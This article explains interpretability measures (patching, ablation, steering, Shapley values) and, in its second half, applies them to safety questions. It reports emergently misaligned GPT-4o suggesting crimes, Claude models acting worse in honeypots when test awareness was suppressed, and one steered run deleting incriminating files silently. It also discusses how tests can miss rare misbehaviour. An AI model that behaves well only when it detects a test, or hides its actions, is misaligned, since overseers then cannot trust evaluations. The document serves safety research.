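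Mueller and colleagues use a separate score for each aim. Both are calculated from a curve of faithfulness against circuit size, from 0.1 per cent of the connections up to all of them. The circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve, so it is higher for circuits that strongly favour the right answer. The circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and 1, so it is lower for circuits that behave like the model, including its mistakes. Averaging over sizes also accounts for minimality, because a method scores well only if its small circuits work too.

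The table gives both IOI scores from the benchmark and from the competition that Arad and colleagues describe. The ensemble averages the scores of four methods, and path scoring rates whole routes from input to output.

| Method | GPT-2 small: distance (0 is best) | GPT-2 small: ratio (higher is better) | Qwen2.5 0.5B: distance | Qwen2.5 0.5B: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
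| Integrated gradients on inputs | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.02 | 1.63 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 2.30 | 0.49 | 1.21 |
| Ensemble | 0.03 | 2.43 | 0.02 | 1.88 |
| Path scoring | 0.02 | 2.24 | 0.57 | 0.35 |

In GPT-2 small, the methods have nearly the same distance, but the ratio for the ensemble is twice that for attribution patching. The two columns can't describe the same circuits, because if a curve stays within 0.03 of 1 on average, the area under it is close to 1, not 2. Presumably the methods rank connections by signed effect for the ratio and by size of effect for the distance.

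*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that the distance penalises methods for correctly finding components with negative effects, since including them lowers faithfulness. The objection is fair for small circuits, which may contain these components without enough of the helpful ones. It matters less for larger circuits, because the full model contains these components too and has a faithfulness of 1 by definition.

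Scores of this kind can't show whether a method has found the right connections, because nobody knows which connections are right in a trained language model. Mueller and colleagues therefore trained a model to implement a known IOI circuit and computed the probability that a method ranks a true connection above a false one. Integrated gradients on activations reached 0.81 and attribution patching reached 0.73, but exact patching reached only 0.28, which is lower than the 0.44 from ranking connections at random.

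Only three teams entered this track of the competition, and the largest model had 8 billion parameters. The best entries refined existing scores instead of replacing them.

### Does a component carry an operation?

All the tests so far check whether the circuit accounts for a behaviour on prompts like those used to find the circuit. Researchers often also say what a component does, for example that a head "selects addition". *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tests that kind of claim by inserting the head's output from one prompt into the model's run on a prompt for a different task. If the head carries the instruction to add, its output from an addition prompt should make the model add when given a subtraction prompt.

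Quirke used three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and short questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. He looked for heads that met three weaker conditions: ablating them damaged one kind of question more than the others, a simple classifier could read the task from their outputs, and restoring their clean outputs repaired the damage. Restoring a head everywhere undoes its ablation by definition, so he restored it separately at the prompt positions and at the answer positions. This test shows when the model needs the head, but not what the head contributes.

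Ablating the five selected heads in Qwen2.5 7B lowered the log-probability of the right answer to time questions by 1.875, which divides the probability by about 6.5. The largest drop on any other kind of question was 0.486. Restoring the clean output of the leading head, 0.0, repaired 82% of the damage when done over the prompt and 6% when done over the answer. The head therefore seemed a good candidate for carrying the operation.

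Quirke then moved the head's output from a prompt that adds hours to a clock time into one that subtracts them. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209, but the corresponding rise was 1.338 in a control where the output came from a prompt asking for the same operation as the receiving prompt. Implausible answers in the right format also became more likely. The head's output had therefore carried something general about the prompt rather than the instruction to add.

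| Model and type of question | Head | Damage repaired over the prompt | Change in the source answer's log-probability after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | 0.0 | 0.82 | +1.209 (control +1.338) |
| Llama, digits | 0.5 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons | 8.11 | 0.95 | −0.21 |
| Mistral, dates | 25.12 | 1.02 | +0.001 |

None of the tested heads or groups of heads carried an operation cleanly into another prompt. Quirke cautions that the full test with controls covered only roughly 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type, with 25 questions per type. It also covered only attention heads, so the instruction could be in an MLP layer, in a direction of the residual stream or across several heads.

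We also learn little from a failed transfer unless the method can detect a successful one. Adding a known task vector to a Qwen prompt that didn't specify the task raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800. The same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, which is the harder condition under which the heads were tested. In a tiny transformer trained on addition and subtraction, a similar intervention did override the prompt, raising the rate of switched answers from 0.04 to 0.94, compared with 0.33 for a random change of the same size. But this worked in only one of three training runs, because the other two never formed a compact signal to transfer.

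The result about necessity still holds. Head 0.0 matters for time questions, and the repair shows that it matters while the model reads the prompt. Calling it a head that selects addition would require evidence that Quirke looked for and didn't find.

### Choosing a measure

The table matches common questions about a circuit to measures. A score near zero rules out less than it seems to in every row.

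| Question | Suitable measure | What a score near zero shows | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where in a large network should I look first? | Attribution patching or integrated gradients, then exact patching | The estimated effect of the component is small | That it doesn't matter; it may be saturated or a backup |
| Which components does the behaviour need? | Noising one at a time | The model manages without this one on these prompts | That it isn't used; it may be one input of an OR gate |
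| Which components can restore the behaviour? | Denoising one at a time | Its clean value alone isn't enough | That it isn't needed; it may be one input of an AND gate |
| Which components write the answer? | Direct effect on the logits | It writes little towards or against the answer | That it has no influence through later components |
| Which components take over after a failure? | Ablation before and after removing the main components | It matters no more once those components are gone | That it backs up nothing else |
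| How much credit does each component get? | Shapley value | Its effects average out to little | That they are small in the intact model; they may cancel |
| Is this set sufficient? | Faithfulness, noising everything outside the set | The set alone does no better than the fully ablated network | That its parts are irrelevant; one missing part may be enough to break it |
| Is this set necessary? | Loss of the behaviour after noising the set | The rest of the network can do the task | That the set doesn't normally do it |
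| Does the set include the backups? | Gap between circuit and model after removing the same parts from both | Nothing is missing for the removals tried | That nothing is missing for other removals |
| Can I ignore everything outside the set? | Largest change in output over many combinations of outside parts | None of the combinations tried matters | That no combination does |
| Does a component carry an operation? | Transfer to another prompt, minus the effect of matched controls | Its output didn't bring the operation into that prompt | That the model has no such signal elsewhere |

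## Which measure answers which question about a safety-relevant behaviour?

Safety analysts use these measures to decide, for example, which parts of a model to monitor, whether a fix has worked and whether to release the model. To measure the behaviour itself, researchers usually collect whole responses and have another model grade them, because a single logit difference is not enough to detect malice or deception.

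### Adding and subtracting a persona

Fine-tuning is further training on a small, specific dataset. Fine-tuning a model on bad answers in one area, such as insecure code, can make it malicious in unrelated areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o fine-tuned on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for ways to make money quickly.

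Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the features behind this change. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into a large number of features of which only a few are active at once, on the middle layer of GPT-4o. Each of its 2.1 million features has a direction in the model's activations. Their search had three steps:

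1. Run 44 test prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning, and keep the 1,000 features whose average activation rose most.
2. Add each feature's direction to the original model's activations at every token, and keep the ten that cause the most misalignment. This operation is called steering.
3. Subtract the same directions in the misaligned models and check that misalignment falls.

Strong enough steering breaks any model, so they limited its strength to keep incoherent responses to at most 10 per cent. The most effective feature, which they call the toxic persona, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

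Adding a direction tests sufficiency, as denoising does, but the added value may be one the model never produces. A positive result therefore supports only the claim that the direction can cause the behaviour, possibly through a dormant pathway. In this case, the feature's activation also rose in every emergently misaligned model that the researchers examined, and the size of the rise separated all of these models from the aligned ones. This evidence is correlational, but a dormant pathway would not produce it.

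Subtracting a direction can make a feature look more necessary than it is, because it can also offset misalignment from other sources. Suppose a misalignment score of 5 consists of 1 from the persona feature and 4 from something else. Subtracting 5 along the persona direction brings the score to 0, but setting the feature to zero only brings it down to 4. To claim that the misaligned model needs the feature, a researcher should return it to its level before fine-tuning and measure how much misalignment remains.

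Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm and satire feature did produce factual errors. No single feature produced the same mix of bad behaviours as any of the fine-tuned models. The evidence therefore supports the claim that this feature can raise and lower misalignment, but not that the two are the same thing.

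The two-way test could also be applied to refusal. A direction passes if adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests and subtracting it makes the model refuse less often. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) applies the test to persona features in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, with the same 10 per cent limit on incoherence.

### Injected signals and natural ones

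*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence that injected and natural signals can take different routes. The researchers fine-tuned language models to report their own internal values, such as the activation of one neuron on a given word. Models that learned only from natural values reported them accurately. But when a neuron's value was replaced while the model was running, the reports often did not match the new value, especially for neurons in late layers. The models had learned to infer the value from something correlated with it.

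Adding replaced values to the training data fixed most of this. Even then, natural and injected values travelled through partly different sets of attention heads, and some of the heads for injected values became active mainly during interventions. A steering experiment on a safety behaviour could likewise find heads that carry the injected signal but miss some that carry the natural one. Tang and colleagues consider a model's introspection faithful only if it does well on both natural and injected values, and the same standard suits claims about what a feature does.

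### Does the model behave well because it detects a test?

Developers test models on invented scenarios, so a model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic investigates this by steering against directions that seem to represent being tested. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's 2025 report on the model's pre-release tests, describes experiments with 14 such directions. Ten came from sparse autoencoder features, and four came from subtracting activations on paired prompts, such as one describing a test and one describing an ordinary conversation.

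The main tests were honeypots, scenarios that tempt the model with an apparent chance to misbehave unnoticed.

| Test | Responses that mention being tested | Misaligned actions | Misaligned actions with a direction inhibited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypot prompts | Over 80% | 0 | At most 8–9%, and 0–5% for most directions |
| 50 research sabotage prompts | 100% | 0 | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

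Inhibiting ten random features at the same strength produced no misaligned actions on the honeypots. This control was needed because a strong enough push in any direction might make a model misbehave. The result is evidence that the model's good behaviour on honeypots depends partly on what these directions represent. It doesn't show that the model would misbehave in 8 or 9 per cent of similar situations in real use, since no real user runs the steered model.

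Anthropic discusses two other explanations. The directions might represent ethical behaviour as well as awareness of testing, although the paired prompts mention neither good nor bad conduct. Steering might also have damaged the model's reasoning. In one steered run, the model deleted incriminating files without discussing the deletion, whereas the unsteered model usually discusses its misbehaviour.

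In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic used better controls. It took the random directions from pairs of similarly structured sentences unrelated to safety, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. Of the four test-related directions, only the one that contrasts testing with conversation had much effect. Inhibiting it caused a moderate increase in misaligned behaviour in simulated audits, mostly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the system prompt. In three tests of whether the model would commit sabotage, blackmail or a frame-up on its own initiative, misalignment stayed near zero.

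That near-zero result is reassuring only if the intervention removed the model's awareness of being tested. Anthropic checked this on the blackmail scenario with an activation oracle, a model that describes activations in words. Inhibition nearly eliminated explicit mentions of testing. The oracle also detected awareness in the activations less often, but still at a fairly high rate. The experiment therefore shows only how the model behaves when its awareness is reduced.

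The rise in cooperation with misuse is also ambiguous. Anthropic suggests that the model may recognise misuse partly by considering whether it is being tested, in which case it would do the same with real users. Inhibiting the direction would then disable a safeguard that works in deployment.

Results from later models haven't settled the question. In Claude Opus 4.7, the same kind of inhibition affected deception and important omissions slightly more than in earlier models, but the effect was still modest. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. Its summary for Claude Mythos 5 from the same month reports significant awareness of being tested that the model doesn't always put into words.

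Finding a representation in a model does not show how strongly it affects behaviour. At each training stage of the Olmo models, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) measured representations that distinguish tests from real use. They were present before fine-tuning, grew during supervised fine-tuning and then stayed stable, while the effects of steering kept growing at every stage. Measuring the representations alone would have missed the later growth in steering effects. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B along a similar direction and changed its behaviour on three tasks. Matched random directions reproduced none of these effects, but steering along that direction also modestly lowered the model's accuracy on general tasks.

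### Would the behaviour disappear without this part?

Ablating one head tests only that head's effect, and can miss effects that appear when several heads are ablated together. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) measured this in models that answer questions about images, using cases where the image contradicts what the model learned in training. This is not a safety behaviour, but the measurement problem is the same. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating 21 heads together made the model abandon its learned answer on many examples. On 85.5 per cent of those examples, ablating any one of them alone did not. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3 per cent, and one head accounted for 60.3 per cent of the group's effect.

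A decision threshold can produce this pattern without any self-repair. Suppose the learned answer leads by 3 logits and three heads contribute 1.2 each:

| Heads removed | Lead of the learned answer | Does the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | No |
| One | 1.8 | No |
| Two | 0.6 | No |
| Three | −0.6 | Yes |

Counting changed answers would give each head a score of zero, while measuring the lead would give each an effect of 1.2. In the image models, single ablations lowered the lead by 0.2 to 1.7 logits. A graded metric is therefore useful even when the behaviour is all or nothing. For a behaviour like blackmail, this could mean comparing the probability of the harmful action instead of counting how often the model takes it.

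When one component is ablated, backup components can compensate, so even a graded metric may barely change. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) ablated heads that suppress refusals, one at a time, to make reasoning models safer. It names this self-repair as one reason the ablations had limited success. Conditional co-ablation is a better way to look for backups because it retests the other components after removing the main ones. If ablating one component has little effect, the behaviour survives without it on those prompts but may still depend on it in other conditions.

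### Which part writes a reward?

A reward model gives each answer a score, and developers train language models to produce answers that score highly. If the reward model gives the wrong answers higher scores, the models trained with it will learn to produce them. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) adapts direct logit attribution and patching to reward models. A reward model outputs a single number, so its score is a sum of contributions along one fixed vector, apart from a final normalisation.

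The software can noise, denoise or zero a component. Noising and denoising use two answers to the same prompt, with the better one as the clean input and the worse one as the corrupted input. Zeroing needs only one answer.

Nadaf's main experiments use only noising, so they support claims about what the reward needs and none about what could restore it. They cover one pair of answers for each of three qualities in two reward models with 8 billion parameters. The strongest components in the model called Skywork, on the helpfulness pair, were:

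| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution to the reward | Last MLP layer, 5.60 | Second-last MLP layer, 1.90 | Third-last MLP layer, 0.91 |
| Noising effect | First MLP layer, 30.31 | Second MLP layer, 11.53 | First attention layer, 6.09 |

The two rankings had a correlation of −0.445 for this pair. Across all six combinations of model and quality, the correlation ranged from −0.445 to 0.125, and four of the six were negative. Nadaf concludes that direct contributions don't predict causal importance, because other pathways compensate when a late layer is noised.

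That explanation can't be right for the last MLP layer, because only the final normalisation comes after it. A likelier cause is that the software copies activations position by position, only up to the length of the shorter text, while the model computes the reward at the last token. If the better answer is the longer one, the copying stops before that token, and patching the last MLP layer has no effect on the reward, however much the layer contributes.

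The large effects in early layers may have a similar cause. The two answers contain different words at the same positions, so copying an early layer's output mixes two texts. The noising effect of 30.31 is nearly five times the average gap of 6.4 between better and worse answers on helpfulness, so this patch did much more than remove a preference. The direct contributions support the claim that the last layers write most of the score. The noising results show that the score depends on early layers processing the right text, which probably holds for any model and any quality.

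Nadaf also steered Skywork along directions for concepts. Adding a direction for confidence raised the reward by 0.766 per unit of strength, and adding one for hedging raised it by 0.711, although these concepts are near opposites. For all six concepts, the increase was 2.8 to 3.0 times the direction's alignment with the reward vector. We would expect this nearly constant ratio if the added vector reached the output almost unchanged, so the steering mostly repeats the direct calculation. On actual text, Skywork gave a lower reward to confident answers than to cautious ones with the same content. That comparison used only two pairs, but it suggests that adding a concept's direction may raise the reward even when expressing the concept in text does not.

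### What would further training disturb?

Developers often keep training a model after its safety tests. To estimate what one small training step will do to a safety metric M, we need two gradients. Let w be a component's weights, L the loss on the new training data and r the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Plain gradient descent changes the weights by −r · ∂L/∂w, so:

change in M ≈ −r × (∂M/∂w · ∂L/∂w)

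The component's sensitivity, ∂M/∂w, is only half of the answer. Suppose two components have one weight each, and r is 0.01:

| | ∂M/∂w | ∂L/∂w | Estimated change in M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component A | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Component B | 0.5 | 3 | −0.015 |

M is four times as sensitive to A as to B, but this training step changes only B. Sensitivity measures how much a change to the weights would matter, but which weights change depends on the new data.

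Thirty-five steps of training on secure code, with four examples each, almost eliminated the emergent misalignment that insecure code had caused, so it is safer to measure a model again at intervals during longer runs. Miles Wang and colleagues found that the activation of the toxic persona feature rose substantially when 5 per cent of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. The score became nonzero at 25 per cent bad data for health advice and 75 per cent for code. Activation does not measure the feature's importance, but steering had already shown that the feature was worth watching.

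### Sharing responsibility between features

An analyst may want to know how much of a model's misalignment each of several features accounts for, perhaps to decide which to work on first. Shapley values would answer this. Steering each feature separately would not, because their effects may overlap. The ten persona features have 1,024 on/off combinations, so collecting one response to each of the 44 test prompts for every combination takes 45,056 responses, which is feasible. "Off" could mean the feature's level before fine-tuning. The scores would help to set priorities, but finding out whether correcting the top feature alone makes the model safe would require testing that directly.

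### The costs of two mistakes

If an analyst wrongly declares a component harmless, they stop monitoring it and may leave it out of later joint tests. The model's behaviour hasn't changed, so anyone who keeps testing the whole model may still catch the problem. Wrongly declaring a behaviour removed is usually worse, because people stop looking for it and developers may then release the model or relax other safeguards.

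Small samples make it easy to mistake a rare behaviour for an absent one. If a model misbehaved in 3 per cent of honeypot situations, a test with 100 independent prompts would find no misbehaviour about 5 per cent of the time. With 50 prompts, a rate of 6 per cent would go unnoticed about as often. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3,000 prompts without misbehaviour.

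The retraining experiments on GPT-4o show a second way to go wrong. Training the misaligned model on correct health advice reduced its misalignment score to 0.5 per cent. But the model was still more likely to write insecure code than a copy retrained on secure code, and the misalignment score didn't measure this remaining part of the original fault.

The opposite error is to blame a harmless component. This usually wastes some follow-up experiments. It does more harm if someone then suppresses the component, since that can make the model less capable, and the analyst may believe the problem is solved. Weak leads are still worth following up. If missing a dangerous component is as bad as running 1,000 follow-up tests, testing is worthwhile for any component with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous.

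METR (2026), an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, raised similar concerns when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It suspected that similar behaviours had gone undetected, and recommended investigating evaluation awareness more deeply.

### Single tests and joint tests

Testing components one at a time is faster than testing them in combination. In Nadaf's experiments, computing direct contributions for one pair of answers took about 10 seconds, and noising all 64 attention and MLP layers one at a time took about 30 minutes. For all 695 answer pairs in the dataset, the first would take about two hours and the second about two weeks. Noising every pair of layers would take about 16 hours for just one pair of answers, because there are 2,016 combinations. Single tests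 are also easier to interpret. Ablating a group can hide components that push in opposite directions, and removing many parts can make a model too incoherent to misbehave, which looks like a successful fix.

Joint tests are useful for safety claims because these are claims about absence, such as that a behaviour is gone or that nothing in a set of components matters. Single tests are weak evidence for such claims because the parts may substitute for one another. In Qwen-VL 7B, single ablations would have missed most of the answers that depended on the group.

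Conditional tests are a reasonable compromise. After finding the main components with single tests, an analyst can remove them together and test the remaining layers one at a time, which takes about as much compute as the first round. The joint removal needs two controls. Removing random sets of the same size shows how much of the effect is general damage, and a test of ordinary abilities shows whether the model still works. If the behaviour persists after the joint removal, the second round shows which of the remaining layers now support it.

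| Safety question | Measure | Claim that a positive result supports | Control or check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can this part cause the behaviour? | Steering towards it, or denoising | It can cause the behaviour under this intervention | Random directions of equal strength, and a limit on incoherence |
| Does the model normally use it? | Natural activation, plus a return to its normal level | The behaviour on these prompts depends on it | Check that the intervention removed the signal |
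| Would the behaviour disappear without these parts? | Joint ablation, then conditional ablation of the rest | The model needs the set on these prompts | Random sets of equal size, and tests of ordinary abilities |
| What would a little more training disturb? | Gradients of the safety metric and of the new loss | One small step would change the metric by about this much | Repeat the measurement during training |
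| Which part writes the output? | Direct effect | It adds this much to the score | Noising with matched positions |
| How is responsibility shared? | Shapley values | This is its average share of the total | State what "off" means |
| Has a fix worked? | Behavioural tests on new prompts, plus the conditional tests above | The behaviour is rarer than a stated rate | Enough prompts to detect that rate |
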